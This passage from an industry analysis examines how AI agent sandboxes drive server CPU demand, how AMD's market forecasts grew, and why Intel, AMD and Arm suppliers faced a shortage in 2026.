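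Memory can cancel the saving in chips, because an idle sandbox frees its core but keeps its memory. If each sandbox reserves 8 gigabytes, as in Amazon's training runs, 10,000 of them reserve 80,000 gigabytes. Servers with 768 gigabytes per 192-core chip would again need about 104 chips to provide that much memory, however well the operator shares the cores.

While a sandbox waits for the model, the operator can save a snapshot of its memory and disk to storage and give the memory to another sandbox. The operator restores the snapshot when the next command arrives. Saving and restoring take time, so snapshots help only when the pauses are long. Amazon's sandboxes were idle most of the time, but that time was split into many pauses, and a fast model can write the short output of a typical TraceLab call in a few seconds.

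Snapshots also let an operator branch a sandbox, which means starting several copies from one saved state. This suits RL, where the model attempts each task several times from the same starting point. Suppose set-up takes 30 core-seconds (one core working for 30 seconds) and each of eight attempts takes 60. Eight separate sandboxes would use 720 core-seconds, while one set-up followed by eight branches would use 510, or 29% less. The branches can also share memory, because the system copies a block only when a sandbox changes it. Branching partway through an attempt can save more, since the trainer can then try several continuations without replaying the earlier commands.

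Caching means keeping a result and reusing it instead of computing it again. A build system can recompile only the files that changed, and a server can keep unpacked software packages for every sandbox that needs them, as DeepSeek does with its shared read-only files. The test suite still has to run on each new patch, and that is often the heaviest part of a coding task. Cached test results also need care in training, because an outdated one gives the model the wrong score.

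Faster cores finish each call sooner. Nvidia says that Vera runs sandboxes more than 1.8 times as fast as "the latest x86 CPU" under full load, but its text does not make clear whether the comparison is per core or per chip. If it is per core, about 4,400 Vera cores could finish as many tasks as the 8,000 busy cores in the example. At 88 cores per chip, that is 51 Veras, more than the 42 Turins they replace. The buyer still gets quicker answers and may keep GPUs from waiting. The gain could be smaller than 1.8 times in practice, since Adiletta and colleagues gained little by more than doubling the clock speed of an Intel chip.

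### Forecasts of the server CPU market

AMD has published three forecasts for 2030 within about eight months.

| Date of forecast | Growth per year | Server CPU market in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | about 18% | $60 billion |
| First-quarter results call, 2026 | more than 35% | more than $120 billion |
| July 2026 | more than 50% | about $220 billion |

On its first-quarter call, AMD (2026) attributed the higher growth to the CPU work that inference and agents create, in addition to the CPUs that serve as hosts. HotHardware (2026) attributes much of the doubling to CPUs that buyers install specifically for agents. The investment bank UBS had forecast $170 billion by 2030, according to Wccftech. AMD gave a higher forecast of $220 billion in July and repeated it in August (*Q2 2026 Advanced Micro Devices Inc Earnings Call*, 2026).

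All three forecasts are consistent with the same starting point. In its July slides, AMD put the 2025 market at about $26 billion, and five years of annual growth at 18%, 36% or 53% would bring it to about $60 billion, $120 billion or $220 billion. Between November and July, AMD raised its growth forecast by 35 percentage points, which nearly quadrupled the projected market.

AMD has also raised its own sales outlook. In August its chief executive, Lisa Su, expected server revenue to grow more than 80% in the second half of 2026 and more than 70% in 2027. On 3 November she said that it would double in 2027, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *AMD Stock Surges After Hours As Q3 Sales Surge 45%* (2026). If the market grows 53% a year, AMD would probably have to take customers from its rivals to achieve this. AMD's slides give it 46% of server CPU revenue in 2026, and doubling its revenue in such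 a market would raise its share to about 60% in 2027. The market may instead be growing faster than the July forecast, since forecasts have already been raised twice.

The forecast adds up three segments, which AMD's finance chief, Jean Hu, described at a June 2026 conference as traditional general-purpose computing, head nodes and agentic AI (AMD, 2026). A forecaster multiplies the number of chips in each segment by an average price. For head nodes, the number of host CPUs follows from a forecast of accelerators and the number of hosts each needs. The agentic segment is the hardest to predict because it takes something like the sizing formula above, with guesses for the number of agents and the cores each one uses. Hu expected that segment to make up more than half of the $120 billion market, according to Semicon Alpha, a newsletter on chip stocks.

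Forecasts also differ in what they count. In December 2025, an analyst asked AMD why Nvidia's figure for the AI market was several times larger than AMD's. AMD (2025) told investors that its data-centre totals cover silicon it could compete to supply, including custom accelerators and some networking. A forecast that includes whole servers and buildings will be much higher for the same number of chips.

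Most of the growth in AMD's CPU forecast comes from its accelerator forecast, which rises from about $200 billion in 2025 to $1.4 trillion in 2030. Buyers would spend 16 cents on CPUs for every accelerator dollar in 2030, up from 13 cents in 2025. AI's share of CPU spending changes more than that ratio, because most of the CPU money in 2025 went to ordinary servers. If CPU spending on ordinary servers grows 10% a year, to $42 billion, that leaves $178 billion for AI in 2030, or about 13 cents per accelerator dollar. If accelerator spending reached only $700 billion, the same 13 cents would give $89 billion for AI, and the whole CPU market would be about $131 billion, close to AMD's forecast from the spring.

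Forecasts in dollars are a poor guide to the number of CPUs per GPU. AMD quotes prices of about $12,000 to $15,000 for top server chips. At $12,000 each, the forecast $178 billion would buy about 15 million CPUs. If an average accelerator costs $50,000 in 2030, which is only a guess, the forecast $1.4 trillion would buy 28 million, or about two for every CPU. If large buyers paid half as much for their CPUs, the ratio would be about one to one.

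Price changes could also move the total without any change in demand. When an analyst at the June conference asked Hu whether competing forecasts assumed the same unit growth and differed only in price, Hu began the answer with the three segments. According to Semicon Alpha, AMD's management expected about two thirds of its 70% growth in CPU revenue for the second quarter of 2026 to come from selling more chips, which would mean roughly 45 to 50% more of them. The rest comes from higher average prices, partly because customers chose more expensive models and partly, presumably, because chips were scarce. Some of that price increase could reverse if supply catches up before 2030.

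Better use of cores could shrink the agentic segment in the same way. If agents accounted for half of the $220 billion and operators halved the cores each agent needs, the market would shrink by $55 billion, unless cheaper agents led people to run more of them. That may well happen, since the price of a sandbox helps limit how many agents a company runs. The size of this effect is unknown, and AMD's published figures don't show what the company assumed about it.

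Su told analysts that CPUs would take a larger percentage of each gigawatt of new computing, and that this demand was "largely additive" to the demand for GPUs, because agents need accelerators to run their models before they create any CPU work. Both statements cannot be fully true at a site with a fixed power supply. Ignoring cooling and other overheads, accelerators get about 857 megawatts of each gigawatt at Fairwater's 1:6 ratio of CPU to accelerator power, and 750 megawatts, 12.5% less, at 1:3. CPU demand is additive only if operators can add power capacity, or if the remaining accelerators do more useful work because they spend less time waiting for tools.

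## How severe is the server CPU shortage?

In 2026 many buyers could not get the server CPUs they wanted to pay for, although AMD's and Intel's forecasts assume that they can. By November both companies said that demand exceeded what they could ship. Yet some system builders that serve ordinary American companies reported little trouble getting server CPUs. The severity of the shortage depends on who is buying, and prices are a poor measure of it.

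### How a shortage shows itself

Chipmakers change the list prices of server CPUs only occasionally, and their largest customers negotiate prices in advance. A shortage therefore doesn't push prices up enough to make some buyers give up, as it does with copper. When orders exceed output, the supplier decides how many chips each customer gets (its allocation), and the remaining orders wait.

Higher prices would also do little to reduce demand from AI companies. Sandboxes are a small part of the cost of Amazon's training runs, so doubling the price of CPU time would add only a few per cent to the total. The same increase would matter much more to a retailer replacing its web servers.

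The lead time is therefore a better signal than the price. Roughly:

lead time in months = unfilled orders ÷ chips shipped per month

Suppose a supplier ships 100,000 chips a month and has 50,000 unfilled orders. A new customer waits about two weeks. If orders then run at 120,000 a month while output stays the same, the backlog grows by 20,000 a month. After a year it is 290,000 chips, and the wait is almost three months.

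A CPU takes 18 to 28 weeks to make, from blank wafer to shipment, so the length of these waits indicates how much of the supply is already claimed. A supplier that delivers in a week or two is shipping from stock. If the wait is two or three months, earlier customers have claimed the chips in packaging and test and some of those still in the factory. At six months, they have claimed nearly everything in production.

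Long waits also lead buyers to order more. A company that uses 1,000 CPUs a month needs about 500 on order when delivery takes two weeks, but 6,000 when it takes six months. It would have bought the additional 5,500 later anyway. A buyer may also place the same order with two suppliers and cancel the slower one. Lead times can therefore grow much faster than the real need for chips.

Large customers try to avoid the queue by signing long-term agreements that commit them to buy a certain amount and the supplier to deliver it. These agreements are good evidence that buyers expect the shortage to last, because buyers who sign them give up the freedom to cancel.

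### From October 2025 to November 2026

Intel gave the first clear warning in October 2025. It said demand exceeded supply and the shortage could last well into 2026, mainly because it lacked capacity on its older Intel 10 and Intel 7 nodes, according to CRN Asia's *Intel warns of CPU shortage*. In January Intel reported very strong demand for "traditional servers" and said it was already working with key customers on their needs beyond 2026.

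Reuters, citing unnamed people with knowledge of the delays, reported in early February that Intel had warned Chinese customers of waits of up to six months for server CPUs (RTÉ, *Intel, AMD notify customers in China of lengthy waits for CPUs*). Intel was rationing its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons, and prices for its server products in China had generally risen by more than 10%. Waits for some AMD products had reached eight to ten weeks. Intel told Reuters that it expected supply to improve from the second quarter, and AMD said it was confident of meeting demand worldwide.

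Three days later Wong and Patel wrote that frontier AI labs were running out of CPUs for reinforcement learning, and that Intel had unexpectedly used up its inventory and planned to raise prices across the Xeon line. The loss of that inventory would by itself explain much of the jump in waiting times, since customers who used to receive chips from stock now had to wait for the factory to make them.

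In March, Nikkei Asia reported that PC and server makers were not receiving enough processors. Sims's *It's not just memory anymore* reports that one server maker's wait had grown from two weeks to several months, and that Dell and HP said delays had worsened. HP sells PCs, so its complaint probably concerned PC chips. TrendForce's *The Great Rebalance* reports that Intel and AMD raised prices on some CPU lines late in the first quarter. At a Morgan Stanley conference, Intel's Dave Zinsner said customers had begun to seek long-term agreements, and AMD's Lisa Su said CPU demand had far exceeded her expectations, according to Tom's Hardware's *‘CPUs are cool again,' Intel and AMD reporting spikes in CPU demand* (2026).

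By April Intel had signed several such agreements, including one with Google, and said its first-quarter revenue would have been "meaningfully higher" with more supply. In mid-May Tech Times' *CPU Walkout Confirmed* (2026) reported waits of 8 to 12 weeks for AMD parts and up to six months for some Xeons, compared with a historical norm of one to two weeks. Prices had risen by as much as 20% since March. Those figures come partly from Nikkei Asia, so they are not fully independent of the March report.

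Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, also said in May that demand for the company's first server CPU had passed $20 billion, twice what Arm had first planned to supply, and that wafers were the only limit. Arm had announced the chip only six weeks earlier, and customers' interest at that stage may not lead to firm orders.

In July the Taiwanese server manufacturer Inventec said that component shortages would worsen from the third quarter and could reduce shipments (Lee, 2026, *Memory and CPU supply gaps threaten server shipments in 3Q26*). A week later Hsiao described suppliers pushing Chinese cloud and internet companies into long-term commitments once limited to the scarcest components. On the same day Intel's Lip-Bu Tan called the shortage of advanced wafers, memory and substrates one of the most severe in the industry's history, and Intel warned that most of its extra server chips would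 arrive late in the third quarter or in the fourth.

Intel reported its third-quarter results on 29 October. Data-centre revenue was $7.3 billion, up 78% from a year earlier, according to Intel (2026), but Tan was "disappointed" that the company had been unable to meet demand. Intel now expected the industry to remain short of supply throughout 2027 and into 2028, with the first half of 2027 harder than the second, according to AlphaSense's *Intel Corp Earnings*, a summary of the results call. Nine months earlier, Intel had told Reuters that it expected improvement within about a quarter.

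When AMD reported results on 3 November, Su told analysts that demand exceeded available supply and that AMD was working with its suppliers to secure more wafers, packaging and memory, according to Arab48's *مبيعات مراكز البيانات تقفز 97% وتدفع نمو إيرادات "إيه إم دي"* (2026), an Arabic news report. This was a change from AMD's confident statement in February.

In late November, complaints were mostly about memory. Ferreira (2026), in *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%*, reported that the cost of high-memory CPU servers had tripled, so server makers were raising prices months after customers had signed contracts, and financial firms were paying the increases.

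### How much of the growth is price?

AMD's and Intel's data-centre revenue grew quickly during 2026. The figures for AMD's first two quarters come from its results releases (AMD, 2026). The change in Intel's margin over the year to the third quarter comes from a Japanese report, Mynavi News' *米Intel決算、21％増収も10〜12月期見通し届かず PC低迷で時間外株価は一時21％安* (2026).

| Quarter of 2026 | Intel data-centre revenue | Intel data-centre operating margin | AMD data-centre revenue |
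|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.1 billion, up 22% | 31% | $5.8 billion, up 57% |
| Second | $6.3 billion, up 59% | 40% | more than doubled |
| Third | $7.3 billion, up 78% | 41.5% (23.4% a year earlier) | $8.55 billion, up 97% |

Besides CPUs, AMD's column includes sales of its Instinct accelerators, and Intel's includes sales of custom chips that it designs for other companies. Intel's custom chip revenue more than doubled over the year to the third quarter, so sales of its server CPUs alone grew by somewhat less than 78%.

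Intel expects data-centre revenue to rise by a mid-teens percentage in the fourth quarter, even after losing about $300 million of sales, nearly all of them server chips, to an accident at its Israeli factory. That would bring its 2026 data-centre revenue to about $27 billion, roughly 60% more than in 2025. AMD's server CPU revenue has to be estimated. It is about $18 billion if the whole market is worth about $40 billion, as Intel says, and AMD has a 46% share, as it claims in its slides.

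The clearest split between price and volume is for Intel's second quarter, when server volume rose 9% and the average selling price rose 48%, according to Futurum Research's *Intel Q2 FY 2026* (2026). Futurum wrote that analysis partly with AI, but the two figures imply revenue growth of about 61% (1.09 × 1.48 = 1.61), close to the 59% that Intel reported. More than four fifths of the growth therefore came from a higher average price.

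The average price can rise even if nobody pays more per core, because customers may be buying chips with more cores. Futurum attributes the increase to this kind of shift towards premium products, while Intel, discussing its overall results, cited both a richer mix and "pricing actions". Even if every customer had paid the full 20% increase that Tech Times reported, the richer mix would still account for a rise of about 23% (1.48 ÷ 1.20 = 1.23). The computing capacity that Intel's customers bought therefore grew by more than the 9% growth in chips, but probably by much less than the 59% growth in revenue.

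AMD's growth has come mostly from volume. The second-quarter forecast that Semicon Alpha reported works out to about 47% more chips at an average price about 16% higher. Actual sales may have differed, but the forecast would have to be far off for AMD's growth to resemble Intel's.

For the third quarter, the increase in Intel's data-centre revenue per server chip can only be estimated roughly. Intel expects the whole industry to ship over 30% more server CPUs in 2026 than in 2025. If Intel's own volume grew by between 9% and 30%, its revenue per chip rose by 37 to 63%, or somewhat less without the custom chips. Profit growth also suggests an increase in revenue per chip. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, the data-centre division's operating profit rose by about 65 cents for every additional dollar of revenue. Better yields and lower unit costs helped, but a result that high is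 hard to reach by selling more of the same chips at the same prices.

Intel's forecast of industry growth is also higher than the second-quarter figures imply. UBS estimated Intel's share of the server CPU market at about 60% in 2025 and AMD's at just over 20%. If Intel shipped 9% more chips and AMD 47% more, together they would raise the total by only about 15%. For total growth to reach 30%, the remaining fifth of the market, mostly the cloud companies' own Arm chips, would have to grow by about three quarters. That is possible, since those companies are expanding quickly, but Intel may instead be counting on much higher output in the second half of the year.

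### Could the shortage be smaller than it looks?

The main evidence against a general shortage comes from American system integrators, companies that assemble and install servers for other businesses. A senior executive at one of Intel's integration partners told the trade magazine CRN that he had not seen the kind of shortage Intel described. *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand* (Martin, 2026) reports his explanation that server makers such as Dell and Supermicro had adequate CPU allocations for ordinary companies, whose needs are easy to predict, while hyperscalers ask for everything available. His customers were not yet building data centres for autonomous agents.

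Dominic Daninger, vice-president of engineering at another integrator, Nor-Tech, could readily get AMD's server processors, according to Arab48, relaying CRN. He had more trouble getting memory, especially 32-gigabyte modules. Alexey Stolyar, technology chief of a third integrator, complained that Intel, AMD and Nvidia were all focusing on big deals and giving resellers less attention, according to Martin (2026), in *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record*.

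Three integrators are a small sample, and all three operate in the United States. But they have little reason to play down a shortage, since it would excuse late deliveries. Their accounts are also compatible with Intel's, because a hyperscaler that wants 200,000 chips could receive only 150,000 while a hospital that wants 40 gets all of them from Dell's allocation.

Higher memory prices also inflate CPU orders. A distributor of both products told Reuters that when memory prices began to rise in China in late 2025, customers bought CPUs sooner to lock in the price of the accompanying memory. Because these customers bought early, demand may be weaker once they have their servers.

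Expensive memory can also reduce demand for CPUs, as it has for PCs. In April Intel said that demand for PC chips was outstripping supply. By late October customers were cutting orders because memory prices had made PCs more expensive, and Intel expected its PC revenue to fall by more than 20% in a single quarter. Server customers are less sensitive to price, but the PC example shows that current orders may be a poor guide to demand six months later.

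Higher CPU prices now account for the smaller part of the increase in the cost of memory-heavy servers. A 20% increase on two $12,000 processors adds $4,800 to the price of a server. If that server used to cost $60,000 and its cost tripled, as Ferreira reports for memory-heavy machines, the total increase would be $120,000.

The companies that talk most about scarcity also profit from it. Unmet demand helps Intel justify price increases and long-term agreements, and it supported the case for the $23 billion of new shares Intel sold in August. Managers also look better saying they could not make enough than saying customers did not want the product. SemiAnalysis has an interest too, since it sells research on this market. Still, Intel is spending its own money on the assumption that demand is real. In April it planned to keep 2026 capital spending level with 2025, and by July it had raised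 the plan to more than $20 billion.

Buyers, by contrast, may have an incentive to keep quiet about shortages. A supply-chain source told Lee that some companies were reluctant to mention shortages because they feared their suppliers would send the chips elsewhere. The public record may therefore leave out some companies that are short of chips.

### Did the cloud companies run out?

Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, made the most dramatic claim about the shortage. At a March conference organised by Daytona, the sandbox company, he said that the entire cloud market had run out of CPUs over the previous six months. He cited frequent failures at GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, as an example. Microsoft, he said in remarks quoted in CEOInterviews' *Dylan Patel on CPU shortage*, had sold its spare CPUs, mainly to outside AI labs, and had none left.

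Patel's evidence was a record of how often GitHub went down or failed to save a user's changes, which shows that the site was unreliable but not why. A website can fail because it lacks servers, but also because of a faulty update or an overloaded database. Coding agents probably send GitHub much more traffic than before, which could strain its software no matter how many CPUs Microsoft owned. Only GitHub's incident reports or Microsoft could confirm that the CPU sales caused the outages, and Patel cited neither in the quoted remarks. The link is therefore an unconfirmed inference, even if Microsoft did rent large numbers of CPUs to AI labs.

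According to CEOInterviews' summary of Patel's talk, Amazon tripled the number of CPU servers it installs each year. If it had been adding 10% to its fleet each year, for example, it would now be adding 30%. Wccftech's *Amazon Tripled Its CPU Servers and Still Ran Out* gives the impression that the whole fleet tripled. Amazon could still be short of CPUs even with more installations each year, because its customers' demand may be growing faster.

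### Who is short of what

| Buyer | Hardest to get | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers and AI cloud companies | New Xeon and EPYC chips in very large numbers | Intel's and AMD's results calls; long-term agreements |
| Frontier AI labs | CPU servers for reinforcement learning | Wong and Patel, February |
| Chinese cloud and server companies | Fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons, some AMD chips | RTÉ, February; Hsiao, July |
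| Server manufacturers | CPUs and memory | Sims, March; Lee, July |
| Ordinary US companies | Mainly memory | Martin, October; Arab48, November |

The shortage is most severe for the largest buyers. They want far more chips than they did a year ago, and they would probably buy more at current prices if they could. But they also have the best chance of getting chips, since Intel and AMD sign long-term agreements with them first. A hyperscaler that gets 75% of a very large order is still expanding rapidly. The direct evidence that AI labs ran out of CPUs dates from February, and they may have secured supplies through cloud companies since then.

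The shortage looks worse in China than in the United States. The longest waits Reuters reported were in China, and Hsiao described suppliers pressing buyers there to commit. But the February figures applied to particular older Xeons, and only weeks later server makers elsewhere reported waits of several months. The difference between the two countries may partly reflect who was willing to talk to reporters.

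Older Xeons have had the longest reported waits, and the Israeli accident will further reduce supplies of Intel's 10-nanometre server chips in the fourth quarter. Newer Xeons are scarce despite fast growth. Granite Rapids, made on Intel 3, became the largest family in Intel's server range in the third quarter. AMD's chips have had shorter waits and faster volume growth, so buyers who can use either brand are better off than those whose software or existing servers tie them to Intel.

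## Why can't Intel, AMD and other CPU suppliers produce more?

Intel's own factories are full, and almost every other supplier depends on TSMC, whose most advanced lines are also full. Intel makes its older Xeon server chips on a node it decided not to expand. Its newer Xeons need a node with no spare equipment and a type of package substrate that is scarce industry-wide.

### Which Xeons come from which node

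A recent Xeon contains several dies, often made on different nodes, as Wong and Patel describe. Compute dies hold the cores, and I/O dies hold the connections to accelerators, storage and network cards. Intel still makes the I/O dies on an old node because their circuits gain little from a newer one. The plans for the last two generations in the table come from Hardwareluxx's *Das Datacenter-Geschäft als Retter* (2026), a German report on Intel's third-quarter results.

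| Xeon generation | Compute dies | Other dies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth (Sapphire Rapids) | Intel 7 | none | No new orders since September 2026 |
| Fifth (Emerald Rapids) | Intel 7 | none | On sale |
| Xeon 6 (Granite Rapids, Sierra Forest) | Intel 3 | I/O on Intel 7 | On sale, in full production |
| Xeon 6+ (Clearwater Forest) | 18A | base on Intel 3, I/O on Intel 7 | Launched in spring 2026 |
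| Diamond Rapids | 18A-P | base on Intel 3 | Volume production during 2027 |
| Coral Rapids | 14A | not known | Planned for 2028 |

Every Xeon on sale in 2026 needs some Intel 7 silicon. In October 2025 Intel's finance chief, Dave Zinsner, said the company did not plan to expand Intel 7 capacity and was steering customers towards other products, TrendForce reported. Switching customers to newer Xeons saves Intel 7 capacity, because a top Emerald Rapids chip consists of two large Intel 7 dies with 64 working cores between them, while a top Granite Rapids chip has 128 cores on Intel 3 and uses Intel 7 only for I/O. But each customer who switches increases demand for Intel 3 capacity.

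Intel could also shift Intel 7 wafers from PC chips to server chips, because it makes several generations of its Core processors on the same node. It began doing so in the third quarter of 2025, but said in January that the first of these server chips would leave the factory only late in the first quarter of 2026, at least five months after the shift began. Intel had already used up its stock of finished chips. To keep PC makers supplied in the meantime, it bought more wafers from outside foundries.

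### The explosion at Kiryat Gat

On 14 October 2026 an explosion at Fab 28, Intel's plant in southern Israel, killed two workers and seriously injured a third, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Intel silent on Israeli Fab 28 output after deadly blast*. The neck of a gas cylinder blew up as workers unloaded it from a truck, reports Globes' *Kiryat Gat explosion proves costly for Intel*. The plant makes Sapphire Rapids and Emerald Rapids Xeons as well as laptop chips. (Intel 7 is a renamed version of Intel's 10-nanometre process, so its "10-nanometre server products" are mainly these Xeons.)

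An explosion closed Intel's Fab 28 for two weeks, and Intel planned to restart the plant by 1 November. Intel expects to lose about $300 million of sales in the fourth quarter and a similar amount in the first quarter of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Deadly Intel Fab 28 explosion causes two-week shutdown, to cost $600 million* (2026). Each loss is about 4% of the data-centre division's third-quarter revenue.

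The sales loss lasts longer than the closure because the accident interrupted wafers at every stage of production. Intel has to scrap some of them and could not start new ones for two weeks. Wafers that should have started in late October would have become finished CPUs between late February and May, so some of the loss may fall in the second quarter of 2027, after the period Intel's estimate covers. Zinsner said Intel was still checking which wafers were usable and did not yet know whether the effect would last beyond that period, according to The Straits Times' *Intel shares drop 21% on Israel factory blast, PC weakness*.

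Intel has four factories in Arizona that can run 10-nanometre processes, but Tom's Hardware doubts that they can make up the loss. They were presumably running at full capacity before the accident, and Intel has to qualify each product at a new factory before it can sell chips made there.

### Yield and cycle time on Intel 3

Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, named three limits on server output when the company reported its third-quarter results, according to Martin: the accident, a shortage of substrates, and Intel 3's yield and cycle time (how long a wafer spends in the factory). Companies rarely volunteer that their own yields are too low, so Tan's admission is more convincing than a complaint about suppliers would be.

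Intel designs its chips to tolerate some defects. The three compute dies in the largest Granite Rapids chip have 132 cores in total, and Intel sells the chip with at most 128 switched on, so a few bad cores do not ruin it. Yield has also improved. Tom's Hardware reports that the cost of making chips on Intel 3 fell by about 15% between the first quarter of 2026 and October. If higher yield explained the whole drop, each wafer would now give about 18% more working chips (1 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.18). Some of the saving probably came from cheaper wafers, so the gain is likely to be smaller.

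A better yield raises a factory's output for as long as it lasts, but a shorter cycle time mostly gives a one-time increase. If wafers take 18 weeks instead of 20, two weeks' worth of chips come out early. After that, the factory delivers chips at the same weekly rate as before, unless its slowest machines also process more wafers per week.

Intel cannot redirect PC wafers to server chips on Intel 3, as it did on Intel 7, because it makes almost nothing but data-centre chips on that process. Zinsner acknowledged this at a UBS investor event, according to MarketBeat's *Intel Sees Data Center Chip Shortage Lasting Into 2027 Despite Capacity Push* (2026). Intel will instead convert part of its Oregon site from 18A to Intel 3, giving up capacity intended for Panther Lake laptop chips. Weak PC demand makes this possible, but the converted lines will enter production only in the second half of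 2027.

Making more Xeons on 18A, where output is growing quickly, would avoid the conversion. But the only Xeon on 18A so far is Clearwater Forest, which stacks its core dies on base dies made on Intel 3. Wong and Patel wrote in February that the technique for bonding the two layers had low yields and that the chip was only 17% faster than its predecessor at the same core count. They suspected that Intel did not want to make many. Diamond Rapids should be a better use of 18A in 2027, but Intel cancelled the cheaper mainstream version, which leaves the highest-volume part of its server range without a new generation until at least 2028.

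### Substrates

Xeon 6 and Xeon 6+ use a packaging technique called EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge), which connects neighbouring dies through small pieces of densely wired silicon buried in the package substrate under the dies' edges. Substrates built around these bridges are harder to make than ordinary ones. Intel buys advanced organic substrates from outside suppliers, and Tan described the shortage of them as industry-wide. Making more wafers won't increase Xeon shipments if Intel lacks substrates for the finished dies.

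Demand for these substrates may rise further in 2027. Intel also sells a newer form of the technique, EMIB-T, to companies that design AI chips. In July, Intel said that it had a growing backlog of orders and that customers would raise their volumes in 2027. Those packages need advanced substrates too, so Intel's packaging customers may compete with its own Xeons for them. Diamond Rapids could ease the problem if, as Wong and Patel think, it connects its dies through ordinary wiring across the substrate.

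Intel is now helping to pay for its suppliers' expansion. Zinsner said at the UBS event that substrate makers need capital to grow and that Intel was asking customers to provide some of the cash.

### Why $23 billion does not help sooner

After its $23 billion share sale in August, Intel has more than $50 billion in cash and a $15 billion credit line, according to MarketBeat, and Zinsner said that it did not need to raise more. Some foundry customers are still considering equity stakes or advance payments to secure future production, according to *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals* (Shilov, 2026). A lack of money is therefore unlikely to be holding Intel back. To add capacity, it has to compete with other chipmakers for delivery slots at equipment makers, and then install and qualify each machine.

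Intel was also late to increase its capital spending. At the start of 2026 it planned to cut spending. In January it changed the plan to "flat to down slightly" and explained that money spent in 2026 would support demand in 2027 and beyond. It made the big increase only in July, when it was already turning orders away.

Most Granite Rapids production takes place in Ireland, where Intel plans to nearly double its wafer output. The expansion will come online by the end of 2027, or sooner if Intel can speed it up. If these dates refer to the first wafers, customers will wait 18 to 28 weeks longer for finished CPUs. A wafer started in Oregon in July 2027 could yield finished CPUs in November at the earliest. One started in Ireland at the end of December would yield them between May and July 2028.

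This fits Zinsner's forecast that Intel will fall short of demand throughout 2027 and that the shortfall will ease in 2028. Intel expects the server market to grow about 30% in units. Zinsner expects Granite Rapids shipments to grow faster than the market, but he would not promise that total Xeon shipments would keep up, so Intel may lose market share during the shortage.

Intel's earlier forecasts of relief were wrong mostly because it underestimated demand. Its factories produced more than it expected in both the first and second quarters of 2026, but the shortage still got worse. The 2028 date depends just as much on what customers order over the next year.

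### AMD's supply

AMD builds EPYC processors from small core dies around a central I/O die. It uses the same core-die design in many products, with more dies in the larger chips, and small dies have better yields. AMD has therefore avoided some of Intel's trouble with large dies, but it needs TSMC wafers for every chip.

AMD's current generation of server CPUs, Turin, comes in a standard version with up to 128 cores, made on TSMC's 4-nanometre process, and a dense version with up to 192, made on its 3-nanometre process. The dense version therefore shares TSMC's 3-nanometre lines with the accelerators of Nvidia, Google and Amazon. The next generation, Venice, moves the core dies of its largest version to N2, TSMC's newest node. This takes them off the crowded 3-nanometre lines, but other chip designers want N2 too.

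Venice also needs an advanced packaging step that Turin does not, because it connects its dies with a denser type of connection similar to EMIB. Earlier EPYCs sent signals between dies through ordinary wiring in the substrate.

The reported waits of eight to ten weeks in China don't necessarily contradict AMD's assurance in February that it could meet demand. Assembly and testing take four to eight weeks, so many of the chips customers were waiting for had probably already left TSMC's wafer lines. A serious wafer shortage would have pushed waits towards the 18 to 28 weeks it takes to make a chip from start to finish.

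AMD also had a reason to sound confident, because Intel's customers were looking for another supplier. AMD's admission in November that demand exceeded supply is more credible, because it could lead customers to return to Intel or move to Arm. But AMD expects to double its server revenue in 2027, and wafers for the first half of that year must already be in production or booked. It has probably secured far more supply than it had in 2026, though less than its customers want.

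AMD can shift some wafers between products. The versions of Venice meant for hosting accelerators use the same 12-core die as AMD's desktop and laptop chips, so a weak PC market could free some of those dies for servers. AMD's accelerators also depend on TSMC, so AMD may have to choose between making CPUs and accelerators when advanced wafers are short. Moving production to another foundry takes three to five years.

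### Arm chips as extra supply

Several companies now offer server CPUs with Arm cores. A buyer who can use one has a way around the x86 queue.

| Chip | Cores | TSMC process | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera | 88 | 3 nm | Buyers of Nvidia's Rubin systems or CPU-only servers |
| Arm's own chip (Phoenix) | 136 | 3 nm | Server buyers; Meta is the first customer |
| Amazon Graviton5 | 192 | 3 nm | Amazon and its cloud customers |
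| Microsoft Cobalt 200 | 132 | 3 nm | Microsoft and its cloud customers |
| Google Axion N4A | 64 | 3 nm | Google and its cloud customers |

Most figures in the table come from Wong and Patel, who in February, before the launch of Arm's chip, listed it as having 128 cores. Arm now competes with the companies that license its designs.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google don't sell their CPUs, so a hospital or a server maker can't buy them. The chips still relieve the shortage, because each one can replace a Xeon or EPYC that the cloud company would otherwise have ordered. Amazon also saves money by paying TSMC and packaging companies directly, without Intel's profit margin. But Wong and Patel report that Amazon and Microsoft were buying even more x86 servers at the same time. Microsoft uses Cobalt 200 only for general cloud computing and installs Intel's Granite Rapids as the host CPU beside its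 Maia 200 accelerators.

Vera and Arm's chip can reach buyers who don't have a chip design team, but Ampere Computing, which tried earlier to sell Arm server chips to everyone, did badly. It launched an 80-core chip and then a 128-core one, and found that most business software did not yet run on Arm. Its next chip, with 192 cores, arrived late, and by then AMD could offer as many cores, each with three to four times the performance. Oracle, a close partner, bought $48 million of Ampere's CPUs in its 2023 financial year and only $3 million the next year, although it had halved its software licence fees per core on Ampere machines. The Japanese investment company SoftBank, which also owns most of Arm, bought Ampere in 2025.

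Sellers of Arm chips have better prospects in 2026. More software supports Arm, the chips are faster, and buyers who cannot get enough Xeons have a stronger reason to switch.

China has a source of new Arm CPUs that doesn't depend on Intel or TSMC. Huawei's Kunpeng 950, planned for 2026, has 192 cores, and Wong and Patel think the Chinese foundry SMIC will make it. American sanctions cut Huawei off from TSMC after its 2019 generation of server CPUs, and the next one took five years. But Wong and Patel expect Huawei to hold a significant share of the CPUs in Chinese cloud data centres by 2028. That would help Chinese buyers, who have reported some of the longest waits for Xeons.

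### What it costs to move software from x86 to Arm

x86 and Arm processors have different instruction sets, so a program built for a Xeon will not run on a Graviton. The owner has to compile it again from source code, along with every library that it uses. Often that is nearly all the work, but several things can make it harder:

- The source code may be missing, or belong to a vendor that offers no Arm version.
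- Programmers may have written the busiest parts for specific x86 instructions, such as AVX-512, which processes many numbers at once. Someone has to rewrite those parts.
- x86 processors make one core's writes to memory visible to the other cores in order. Arm processors may reorder them unless the program forbids it. A program with a missing safeguard can work for years on x86 and then fail once a week on Arm, which makes the fault hard to find.
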